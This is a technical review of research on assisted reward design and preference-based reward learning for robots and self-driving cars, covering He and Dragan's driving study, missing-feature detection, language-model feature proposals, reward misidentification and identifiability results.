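Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the assumed penalty for effort. Suppose someone pushes mostly sideways to straighten the cup, but the program tracks only the cup's distance from the table. A much smaller downward push would have produced the same change in distance, so the estimated β is low. In tests with another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the list contained the feature they were correcting.

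A final study, also with 12 people, used these estimates to make the robot learn less from corrections it could not explain. This significantly reduced regret when the relevant feature was absent and made no significant difference when it was present. The robot still does not know what the person wanted, and *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, acknowledges that it should ideally identify the missing feature as well.

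#### The same signal in written rewards

A designer who writes reward weights has fewer ways to show that a feature is missing than someone who can move a robot arm. If her reward can include only minutes and kerbs, she has to reward extra time to send the robot along the longer garden route, which would make it dawdle in every other courtyard. If she has to write one reward for all the courtyards, she may give up on the garden route and submit a compromise, and the program will have no record of her difficulty.

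A separate reward for each courtyard would preserve the conflict. Her reward for the garden would produce a route that no candidate reward explains, and inferring β would reveal the mismatch. He and Dragan's program cannot detect the problem this way because it fixes β at 1 during inference. Adding Bobu and colleagues' test seems feasible because it uses the same kind of likelihood, but the program would have to distinguish a missing feature from an ordinary mistake.

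### Proposing unfamiliar environments

A program could reserve some of its proposals for environments that look unfamiliar, even if the candidates agree about them. ReQueST does something similar when it generates behaviour unlike anything a person has labelled. The acquisition score used by He and Dragan measures only information gain, so the garden would always rank below a courtyard where the candidates disagree about kerbs.

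The program would have to measure unfamiliarity from raw data. If it described each courtyard only by travel times and kerbs, the garden would look like an ordinary paved courtyard. Camera images or full maps would show the difference, much as the raw readings in Lavaland made lava look unusual even though no feature represented it. But the program would also flag harmless novelties, such as paving in a new colour, and each would take some of the designer's time.

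### Asking a language model what is missing

Language models can suggest features because their training text describes many things that people care about. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use this knowledge in a method called ALGAE:

1. The program learns weights for its current features from a person's demonstrations.
2. It plans the best journey under the resulting reward.
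3. It gives a language model both the demonstrated and the planned journey, and asks for one new feature that explains what the person did better.
4. The language model writes code to measure that feature, and the program adds it to the list and learns the weights again.
5. The process repeats until the planned journey is close enough to the demonstration.

Peng and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one feature at a time. In three small grid worlds, the missing feature was the distance to a stove, lava or water. ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 in these worlds, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible journey and 1 is the best. The table shows the average scores for a simulated robot arm that carried coffee to new destinations.

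| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists all features at once | Language model also sets the weights | Random journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The comparison with a demonstration helped most when the missing feature was the distance to the laptop. When it was the distance to a person, the comparison gave no advantage over having the language model write the whole reward. Peng and colleagues found that language models tended to list many irrelevant features when they had no demonstrations.

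In the experiments, the program compared journeys using the true features to determine when to stop, but a real system would not have those features. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead. The method also needs a demonstration in which the missing feature affects the route. For the delivery robot, someone would first have to steer it around a flowerbed, and that person would already have found the edge case.

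#### Corrections in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, in which a person watches the robot's planned motion and types a correction, such as a request not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model determines whether the existing features cover the request and, if they don't, adds one. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features that no longer seem relevant.

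In seven grid-world scenarios that required different combinations of these edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, compared with 0.59 to 1.00 for ALGAE, which can only add features. Both scored 1.00 when the robot needed only one new feature, so FLEX's advantage came from its other two operations.

Twelve people then used FLEX, ALGAE and a third method to correct a simulated arm. Each task had five stages, and the researchers changed the objects between stages to expose new faults. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on performing the task and understanding their intentions. But participants saw the desired motion next to the robot's current one, so the study did not test whether they could recognise a missing feature for themselves.

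Both methods rely on the language model's common sense matching the person's. The model will probably suggest flowerbeds, but it cannot infer that a particular designer wants one corner of a courtyard kept clear for private reasons. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the method has trouble with personal or counterintuitive preferences.

*GRACE* (2025) goes further and has a language model write the whole reward as code from demonstrations. On BabyAI, a collection of grid-world tasks, it reached perfect scores with eight expert demonstrations. Such code can still use only information in the simulator. If the courtyard maps do not mark bedroom windows, no program can calculate how close the robot comes to them.

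#### Turning an absent feature into an ignored one

In assisted reward design, the language model could add a flowerbed count with an unknown weight, without an estimate of how much the designer cares about flowerbeds. The candidate rewards would then differ on the garden, and the garden's score would rise from 0 to 0.61 bits. The program could then show her the garden and let her decide how much flowerbeds matter. EARS already uses language models to build its feature list before it elicits trade-offs.

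With a longer list of features, though, the program may waste questions on irrelevant ones, as EARS did when it used raw observations. It also has to consider more possible rewards. If each weight has ten settings, each added feature multiplies the number of possible rewards by ten.

### Adding a feature midway

When the designer discovers a missing feature, she does not have to discard her earlier work. He and Dragan give a procedure for adding it:

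1. Extend the weight vector from d numbers to d + 1.
2. Take the journeys produced by all the earlier rewards and recompute their feature totals, including the new feature.
3. Use all the rewards written so far to infer a new belief over the d + 1 weights.

The last step multiplies the likelihoods of all the rewards, as in independent design. The program cannot update its previous belief, because the old candidates have no weight for the new feature. It also needs the original journeys, since the old totals do not show how many flowerbed cells each route crossed. Rewards written for paved courtyards still provide no evidence about flowers, so the designer's prior determines how uncertain the new weight is at first.

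The procedure can mislead the program if an earlier environment did contain flowers. Suppose the designer saw the garden before the flowerbed count was added to the list, and accepted the quick route because no sensible setting would change it. The recomputed totals now include the two flowerbed cells the robot crossed. But He and Dragan calculate the normalising constant, Z(w), over all d + 1 weights, as if she could have penalised flowers at the time and chose not to.

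With β at 1, the probability of the true weight would drop from 25% to 0.1%, as it did when she overlooked the flowers. Freedman and colleagues studied this kind of error. The program could avoid it by calculating Z(w) for each old reward using only the features available when she wrote that reward, which would leave the probability at 25%.

He and Dragan do not report whether any of the 14 robotics experts in their study added a feature. Bobu and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and FLEX's developers all chose the missing features in advance. None of these studies measured how often proposed environments lead designers to discover a missing feature. Researchers could test this by secretly removing an important feature from the list, showing some designers proposed environments and others random ones, and counting how many in each group ask for it.

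## The driving experiments

He and Dragan's experiments keep the list of features fixed. They test whether a designer finds better weights when a program picks her environments by information gain than when she sees random or crowded ones. One part of the study uses simulated designers and the other uses 14 roboticists. The study, presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2021, was the first test of assisted reward design.

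### The lane merge

A self-driving car starts at the centre of a three-lane motorway scene and has to move into the leftmost lane. Two other cars drive straight ahead at constant speed, and two traffic cones stand on the road. The reward is a weighted sum of six features. Environments differ only in where the other cars start and where the cones stand. He and Dragan divided the possible positions into steps, which gave about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment.

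The experiments use a toy simulator in which the car is a point with a position, a heading and a speed. Each journey lasts ten time steps. The other drivers never brake or make room, and some of them run into the cones. He and Dragan call their distribution of environments very coarse and say it serves only to demonstrate the method.

The deployment environments place the other cars in a narrower range around the self-driving car, so they are more crowded on average. He and Dragan measure this with a simple score:

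crowdedness = sum of 1/distance to each other car + sum of 1/distance to each cone

If the other cars are 10 and 20 metres away and the cones are 5 and 25 metres away, the score is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.04, or 0.39. Moving the nearer cone to 1 metre raises the score to 1.19, so a single close object can account for most of it. The score also doesn't depend on direction, so a cone behind the car counts as much as one the same distance ahead.

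The deployment range is a tighter version of the development range, so the designer practises on scenes much like those in the final test. Deployment adds no new road layout, third car or pedestrians. The results can show that a reward carries over to busier versions of familiar scenes, but they provide no evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Simulated designers

For the first part of the study, He and Dragan chose one set of weights as the true reward. A program then played the designer, writing proxy rewards according to the exponential formula from inverse reward design. They compared three ways of choosing the next environment:

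- by information gain, from a random sample of 64
- at random from the development pool
- by taking the most crowded environments in the pool

All three started from the same initial environment and ran for nine rounds. He and Dragan tried both joint and independent design. The information-gain search examined 576 environments in total, about 0.2% of the pool, and showed the designer nine of them.

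To test what the program had learned, they took the average weights from its belief, let the car drive by them in 500 random deployment environments, and measured the relative regret:

relative regret = (best reward − reward achieved) / (best reward − worst reward)

All the scores come from the true reward. In the garden, the delivery robot's best route scores −10 and the route through the flowers scores −16. If the worst route scored −22, driving through the flowers would have a relative regret of 6/12, or 50%. Dividing by the range between the best and worst scores makes environments comparable, since the amount of reward at stake varies widely with the placement of cars. But relative regret then ignores the absolute size of the loss. In a courtyard with only two routes, the worse one has a relative regret of 100% whether it loses 8 points or 0.08.

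Choosing by information gain led to lower regret than either alternative, under both joint and independent design. He and Dragan report that the differences were significant at p < 0.05, but they don't name the statistical test, and they show the size of the differences only in charts.

The average weights also did better than the designer's latest written reward. This comparison mixes two benefits, because the belief combines all the evidence so far while the written reward is a single noisy answer. The comparison with random and crowded environments is cleaner because the program inferred the reward the same way each time and only the choice of environments changed.

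It is more surprising that the crowdedness rule did worse than that random choice did, because deployment was crowded by design and practising on crowded scenes should have been good preparation. He and Dragan found that the rule kept selecting similar environments, full of close interactions that earlier rewards had probably already dealt with. Some environments that it rated as easy were useful, such as a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash. Still, taking the top of a ranking of 274,000 scenes almost guarantees repetition. A rule that drew at random from the most crowded tenth might have done better, but the study did not test one.

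The simulation was demanding in one respect, because the inference assumed that the designer was far more reliable than she was. He and Dragan had lowered her reliability as environments accumulated because her rewards otherwise came close to the true one too quickly. The method worked despite this mismatch. But her mistakes were independent and followed the formula that the program used to interpret them, whereas the experts in Booth and colleagues' study tended to share the same misconception.

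It is also unclear how much data the result is based on. The main text mentions six random initial environments, and the appendix says that the results combine five random seeds. Both could be true if the program ran five times from each initial environment, but the paper doesn't explain how the two numbers relate. Every run used the same true reward, so the study cannot show whether a designer with different priorities would benefit as much.

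### Measuring how far a proposal is an edge case

The program searches for informative environments, yet the method's appeal depends on those environments exposing faults. He and Dragan therefore compared the regret in each proposed environment with the regret that the car would face in deployment:

edge-case ratio = average regret in the proposed environment / average regret in deployment

Both averages are taken over rewards drawn from the program's belief. If the average loss is 0.3 in the proposed environment and 0.1 in deployment, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the proposed environment is no more revealing than a typical deployment scene.

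Information gain produced the highest ratios of the three methods. Part of this advantage is built in, because the program favours environments in which candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, and unless the behaviours are equally good, some of the candidates must be wrong. They need not be badly wrong, however, so the high ratios are still informative. A method that learns quickly can also raise the ratio by reducing its denominator, the regret expected in deployment, which makes the method's next proposal look more extreme by comparison.

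Dragan and He's workshop slides illustrate two of these proposals. In one, the car brakes hard and stops, and in the other it crashes.

### Fourteen roboticists

The second part of the study replaced the simulated designer with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution, who worked over Zoom. After ten minutes to get used to the features, they wrote rewards to produce driving they liked over four rounds, with environments from each of the three methods. He and Dragan varied the order of the methods so that practice would not favour any one method.

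He and Dragan could not measure regret, because nobody knows an expert's true reward. Instead, they counted how often the car failed seven tests, which they kept out of both the reward and the search for environments.

| Test | The car fails when it | Matching feature in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overspeed | exceeds the maximum speed | Speed |
| Underspeed | drops below the minimum speed, or reverses | Speed |
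| Discomfort | steers or accelerates too hard | Control effort |
| Collision | comes too close to another car | Other cars |
| Crash | comes too close to a cone | Obstacles |
| Off track | crosses the edge of the road | Road edge |
| Wrong lane | enters the wrong lane while merging | Lane position |

Rewards designed with information gain caused the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. As with the simulated designers, the sizes of the differences appear only on a chart, and the text reports no significance test for this result.

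The violation count is a rough measure of good driving. It adds up every failed test at every time step, so a car that spends five steps in the wrong lane gets five violations, while one that hits another car for a single step gets one. Every test has a counterpart among the six features, and an expert could in principle pass every test by balancing the weights. The study therefore did not test whether proposed environments reveal a feature missing from the list.

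It is also unclear how many rewards each expert designed. He and Dragan report a total of 36 reward designs (four rounds × three methods × three random seeds). If that total covers the whole group, the 14 experts shared nine complete runs, three for each method. If each expert designed 36 rewards, the total would be 504, and each session would have lasted three hours at five minutes per reward. The second reading would make the evidence much stronger, but the word "total" suggests the first.

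The experts also watched how the car drove under their current reward in each newly proposed environment and gave two ratings on a seven-point scale. The difference between the ratings measured how much of an edge case the environment was. He and Dragan report that information gain beat the crowdedness rule on this measure, but they do not claim in the text that it beat random choice. Their description of the score is confusing. It treats a low score as good behaviour and then inverts the score to measure edge cases, which would seem to give higher scores to environments where the car drives well. A figure caption gives the more sensible interpretation, that an environment with a higher rating is more likely to be an edge case.

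#### The workshop version

In 2020, He and Dragan described an earlier version of the study at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It used the same lane merge, crowdedness score and edge-case ratio, but its reward had 11 features. They considered 11 a small number compared with a real driving system, yet still found it hard to write a robust reward by hand. The 2021 paper doesn't explain why the number fell to six.

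In 2020, the researchers also acted as the reward designers. To limit bias, they hid from themselves which method had produced each environment, although an unusually crowded road would have been easy to recognise. Information gain again led to the fewest violations. The researchers used violations instead of regret for the edge-case ratio in this part of the study. Bringing in 14 other people was a clear improvement, although they all came from the same institution and may have had similar ideas about good driving and reward design.

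### Near misses that break no rule

Several of the environments the experts rated highest as edge cases caused no violations. In three of the examples He and Dragan show, the car narrowly avoids a collision.

Information gain can lead to such scenes because it depends on how the candidate rewards divide over what the car should do. Suppose the collision test fails a car that comes within 2 metres of another. In one scene, half the candidates make the car overtake with 2.1 metres to spare, and the other half make it wait behind. No candidate causes a violation, so a search by violation count would rank the scene at the bottom. But the designer's answer could rule out half the candidates, because it reveals how much time she would give up for a wider gap. According to He and Dragan, environments on the edge of a violation push her to specify where her limits lie.

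After a few rounds, most of the remaining uncertainty may also lie in such scenes. Once a designer has corrected one obvious crash, candidate rewards that ignore other cars become improbable. The remaining candidates all penalize collisions and differ mainly in how much room the car should leave.

According to He and Dragan, searching for environments with many violations is common in industry. They give two reasons why a list of violations cannot replace the designer's judgement. A violation is sometimes the right choice, as when a car brakes uncomfortably hard because of an accident ahead. The list is also incomplete, since tailgating passes all seven tests but is undesirable in most situations.

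A search by violation count can also favour scenes where no reward could do well. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw the same weakness in searching for low scores. If two cars and a cone box the self-driving car in, the designer cannot prevent a collision by changing the weights. He and Dragan remove scenes that begin with the self-driving car in a collision, but they don't mention a filter for collisions that become unavoidable a moment later.

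These arguments are plausible, but the experiments don't settle them. He and Dragan never compared a search by violation count with the other three methods. The near misses are selected examples with high ratings, so they prove that a violation search can miss useful scenes, but not how often it would. He and Dragan also judge the experts' rewards by a measure that would give a perfect score to a reward that made the car tailgate everywhere. This is somewhat inconsistent, because the paper considers that measure incomplete.

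### Adaptive stress testing

He and Dragan contrast their method with adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018. They describe stress testing as using an optimiser to vary the scenario and find failures, based only on the outcome of each trial. Stress testing requires failure to be defined in advance, as constraints that the vehicle must not violate.

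If failure for the delivery robot were defined as driving over a flowerbed, the optimiser would soon find the garden. But a designer who had thought of that rule would probably not have left the flowerbed penalty at a placeholder of 0.1. The rule would also report a failure in the courtyard, where the designer wants the robot to cross a single flowerbed cell because avoiding it takes 15 extra minutes.

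When failure is easy to define, stress testing has two advantages. It can run the vehicle once per scenario, while the information-gain search has to plan for 500 candidate rewards in every environment it considers. It also counts a collision as a failure whether the fault lies in the reward, the planner or the prediction of other drivers, whereas He and Dragan assume that everything except the reward works. A developer could sensibly use stress tests for explicit rules and proposed environments for trade-offs that she can't state.

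### Later tests of the same idea

The driving study appears to have no published replication. Liampas's simulations don't test how to choose environments, because the robot works with whichever ones it encounters.

The closest later work is *CRED*, in which people compare two journeys instead of revising a reward. The 2025 version by Tung and colleagues measured how much reward the learned weights lost in environments outside training, as He and Dragan had done. In the grid world, the program searched over variations of one map, and the learned weights were then tested on three others. The average loss was 0.70%, compared with 4.54% when the program generated journeys in the same way but used only the original map. On the street network, the losses were 0.01% and 1.72%, respectively. The results varied widely between runs, and this version did not compare *CRED* with random environments.

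The 2026 version added that comparison, and its search beat random sampling in all three tasks when only the choice of environments differed. Tung and colleagues simulated ten users with different true rewards, whereas He and Dragan had used one. After the last question, the correlation between the learned and the true reward was 0.998 for the lunar lander, 0.979 for the cluttered table and 0.906 for the street network.

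They also recruited 25 people on their university campus. Each person answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table gives the medians.

| Measure | Environments chosen by information gain | Random environments and random journeys | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
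| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of comparison (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences in favour of information gain were significant, except for the comparison with random environments on the table task. In the study with people, the random condition used random journeys as well as random environments, so the choice of environments may explain only part of its lower scores. Tung and colleagues also told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. This provided a true reward to measure against, but left the participants little to discover about their own preferences.

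## Proposed environments compared with passive data

He and Dragan's random baseline drew new environments from the development pool. For the delivery robot, the equivalent is picking twelve new courtyards at random from a city map. A designer can also collect data passively by gathering more labels (judgements about which behaviour is better) in the environments she already has, such as another thousand opinions about routes through the twelve paved courtyards. Or she can release the robot and record a month of deliveries. These approaches have different weaknesses, so the value of a proposed environment depends on which of them it replaces.

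### More labels from the same environments

The designer can't learn about flowers by collecting more opinions about the paved courtyards, just as running more tests there didn't help. Real data is seldom this uniform. More often, the feature that matters varies together with an irrelevant one, so a learning program can predict the answers from either.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the damage from reward misidentification on simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. A neural network learned a reward for each task from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The researchers labeled the comparisons using the true reward, so the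 labels contained no mistakes. The network could also observe everything the true reward depended on. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

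In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one (45 versus 3 in Reacher), so a failure of reinforcement learning does not explain these results.

The errors came from spurious features. In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training trajectories. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the head, so the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. In Reacher, high joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. The learned reward therefore included a small bonus for speed, and the arm folded up and spun fast enough for this bonus to outweigh the rest of the reward.

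The rewards scored well on tests despite these errors because the test journeys came from the same source as the training journeys: an expert policy that took random actions some or all of the time. In none of these journeys did the arm spin as fast as it did after training. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the answers, some rewards that were 99.5% accurate on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than rewards that were 98.5% accurate and trained on less data.

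The figure of 52,326 comparisons also overstates the amount of data, because it counts every possible pair among 324 journeys. Since the answers contain no mistakes, a ranking of the journeys determines every answer, and a sorting program could produce that ranking with about 2,400 comparisons.

#### Does more data never help?

Tien and colleagues repeated the training with 780 and 7,140 comparisons. In Feeding, success rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60%, but it never exceeded 10% in Reacher or 1.3% in Itch Scratching. The larger sets contained more trajectories as well as more comparisons, so the improvement in Feeding may be due to the wider range of behaviour. In HalfCheetah, a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger sets produced a roughly correct reward. These experiments show that a large data set can fail, but not that every larger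 one would.

One attempted remedy, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed, greatly improved performance in Reacher. It did not help in Feeding, where the spurious signal was the sign of a difference that did matter. Another, penalising the policy for leaving the situations in the training data, made performance worse because the policy exploited the penalty too.

Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten journeys from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old journeys, and continued training the reward and the policy. Performance remained poor. They call this a preliminary exploration and still recommend wider coverage and active queries. The new journeys came from the same task and were not chosen for disagreement between candidate rewards. Even so, the result suggests that labelling a policy's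 failures may not be enough to correct a reward learned by a neural network.

### Choosing from data that already exists

A designer who can't create new environments can still choose which of her recorded journeys to label. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this in six small grid worlds deliberately built with spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water coincides with success, although the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, 90% of the training environments share a coincidence, such as the goal being in one particular place, that no longer holds in the test.

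The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of journeys. It selects the recorded journey whose place in the ranking should reveal most about the reward, then finds that place by asking a person to compare it with a few journeys already on the list. The program infers all the other comparisons that follow from the ranking, so people don't have to make them. The table shows the average return of the resulting policies under the true reward, with the same number of human comparisons for each method.

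| Task | Ordinary preference learning | Pairs chosen by information gain | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Water, moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Water, lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door, usually in the upper wall | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Each number is an average over only five runs, and the differences depend mostly on how many of those runs ended with the spurious goal. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence for IMPEC's advantage is not particularly strong. All methods did badly on the door task.

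Choosing individual pairs by information gain often produced results statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary preference learning, so active selection does not guarantee an advantage over passive data. IMPEC also used information gain, but it derived many extra comparisons from its ranking, which may account for much of its improvement.

A selection rule can only find journeys that are already in the pool. Chen and colleagues included moving obstacles partly because an obstacle may stop an agent away from the goal, producing a journey in which the water is still but the agent hasn't succeeded. If such journeys didn't occur by chance, someone would have to create a situation where the water settles away from the goal.

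### What one environment cannot settle

The experiments with larger data sets could not show whether unlimited data from one environment is enough, but the question can be answered theoretically. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a cell marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second cell, y, offers a smaller reward, which the agent collects when a shortest path to x runs through it. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this maze.

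An experimenter can test them by moving the walls. If the agent settles at y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y must be rewarding, and the choice also shows roughly how the two rewards compare. Amin and Singh call this kind of uncertainty experimental, because a different experiment can remove it. Representational uncertainty remains in every environment. For example, behaviour can't show whether an agent's rewards are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20, but this doesn't matter because both lead to the same choices everywhere.

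Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated exactly how much one environment leaves open. They assume a person who acts with some randomness but favours better actions, and a program that knows the exact probability of every action in every state. No amount of further observation could improve on that. Even so, the program can choose any value v(s) for each state s and find a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly:

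reward(s, a) = λ × log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v over the states that action a may lead to

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, λ measures how random the person's choices are, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The values v shift reward between the present and the future without changing the person's choices. In a courtyard with 100 cells and four possible moves from each, the program has to find 400 rewards. The probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so they provide only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom undetermined.

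The last term in the formula depends on where each action leads, so a set of values that explains the behaviour in one layout will usually fail to explain it in another. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, and so do two different discount factors in the same environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the related case of several experts.

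These results apply when every action in every state can have its own reward. The reward function for He and Dragan's car has only six weights, and one scene with enough variety might in principle determine them all. But adding features or letting a neural network learn the reward brings the problem back.

### How fast chosen environments learn

Several environments together can resolve uncertainty about the reward that a single environment cannot, but a designer might get them by chance as easily as by choice. Choosing them has the clearest advantage when each result rules out half of the remaining possible reward functions.

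Suppose she knows the flowerbed penalty lies between 0 and 8 points per cell, and she always answers correctly. In a courtyard where the robot can avoid one flowerbed cell by taking 4 extra minutes, her answer shows which half of the range contains the penalty. The next courtyard splits that half, and so on. Three chosen courtyards narrow the range to 1 point, and ten narrow it to less than 0.01. If the detours are instead random lengths between 0 and 8 minutes, and the penalty is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, narrowing the range to 1 point takes 14 courtyards on average, and matching the ten chosen ones takes about 2,000.

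Amin and Singh use the same idea to identify a whole reward function. Their program first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in each remaining state and taking a gamble that leads to the best or the worst one. Adjusting the odds reveals how good the state is, and a single environment can test all the states at once. The number of environments needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. However, the program must be able to build any environment, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic.

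#### When the world chooses the tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this ideal with a situation more like ordinary use. The robot receives one task after another and proposes a behaviour for each. If the behaviour falls short by more than a set tolerance, a person demonstrates the right one. The researchers prove an upper limit on the number of mistakes, whatever tasks arrive:

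mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / tolerance)

With d = 6 unknown weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 385 mistakes. If the system may choose its tasks freely and rewards lie between −1 and 1, four demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.1. The two numbers measure different things, since the limit counts only the tasks that the robot gets wrong. There is still a real gap, because the number of mistakes provably grows at least in proportion to the number of weights in the worst case.

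The proof assumes an adversary that picks the most awkward tasks, so it has little bearing on typical logs or random sampling. It also supports one argument for passive data. If a robot keeps getting similar tasks, it may never identify the true reward, but it soon stops making mistakes. For example, a delivery robot that will only ever work in paved courtyards does not need to know how flowers affect the reward.

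#### A test with random mazes

Designers usually fall between these two cases, with a limited pool of environments to choose from. Amin and Singh propose a greedy search that picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, given the answers so far. They prove that this search can nearly match what the best possible strategy guarantees with n environments from the same pool, if it can use more than n by a logarithmic factor. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never rules out more candidates later in the search than it would have earlier.

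One test of the search used mazes of 10 × 10 cells, in which one cell was worth 10, five cells were worth 1 and the rest nothing. In each round, the program drew ten random mazes, chose one and observed what the agent would do from every cell. After 25 rounds, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27 over 20 simulations. The better of two random methods reached 0.97, which the search had reached after 16 rounds. With observations from a single maze, the lowest error was above 5.

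Most of the improvement over a single maze therefore came from using many different mazes, even random ones. The remaining difference still matters, because an error of 0.97 is large enough to hide a cell worth 1. The random methods also seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that by then they had already gained the information that random mazes usually provide.

### When useful environments are rare

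A random maze will usually reveal something about the agent, but a random courtyard may contain no flowers. If a share p of the environments exposes a particular fault, the chance of finding at least one in n random draws is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table assumes that one environment in 1,000 exposes the fault.

| Random draws | Chance of at least one useful environment |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% |
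| 64 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 576 | 44% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

A designer who looks at 100 random environments will therefore probably miss the fault. She would need to look at about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

He and Dragan's program draws 64 candidates per proposal, so over nine rounds it searches 576 environments and shows the designer nine. If it always ranks a useful environment first when the candidates include one, she has a 44% chance of seeing the fault, compared with 0.9% for nine random environments. A 95% chance takes 47 proposals, which would require about four hours of her time and, at the reported 4 minutes per proposal, about three hours of computing.

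The search leaves her less to review, but finding the fault still depends on luck. If only one environment in 100,000 exposes the fault, the same 47 proposals have a 3% chance of including one, and she would need nearly 4,700 for a 95% chance. The assumption about ranking is also optimistic, because a courtyard that would settle a disagreement about kerbs could score higher than the garden, and the program would then show her the courtyard instead.

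Increasing the candidate set to 3,000 would give a single round a 95% chance of containing a useful environment, but planning for all the candidates would take about three hours per proposal. A program that builds or modifies environments, as some of Kleine Buening and colleagues' searches do, depends less on which environments are drawn at random.

When useful environments are common, choosing them carefully makes little difference. If one in five exposes the fault, ten random draws will include at least one that does 89% of the time. This may partly explain why choosing at random did as well as choosing by regret in Hopper and HalfCheetah, where almost any change in gravity or body shape could have been informative.

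### Training on the worst environments

Rare environments cause a similar problem even when the reward is right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal misgeneralization, in which a policy learns to pursue the wrong goal because the right one led to the same behaviour in nearly all of its training. In the paper's example, a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is almost always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese when it lies elsewhere. The policy learns this unintended goal itself, whereas in assisted reward design a designer writes the proxy reward.

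An environment distinguishes the two goals by an amount C if some behaviour that is optimal for the unintended goal scores more than C below the best possible score under the true goal. A maze with the cheese far from the corner usually does this. An environment is non-distinguishing if every behaviour that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the true one. The definition is one-sided because the purpose is to discourage the unintended goal.

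#### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximise the average score over a fixed mix of environments but in practice stops short of the best possible average. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the share of distinguishing environments is no larger than that shortfall, a policy that always pursues the unintended goal can count as good enough.

For example, suppose that one training maze in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner, and training stops when the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, even if it scores zero in every maze that distinguishes the goals. But if all the mazes it meets after training distinguish the goals by 0.5, it will lose more than 0.5 in them. The theorem proves only that training can produce such a policy.

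The second theorem concerns minimax regret training, in which an adversary picks the environments where the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy learns to reduce that maximum. If training comes within 0.01 of the lowest achievable maximum, the policy will lose at most 0.01 on average under any mix of the same environments. The argument has four steps:

1. The policy can observe which environment it is in, so some policy behaves optimally in all of them.
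2. That policy has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest achievable maximum is zero.
3. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in each environment.
4. Its average regret over any mix of those environments can't exceed 0.01 either.

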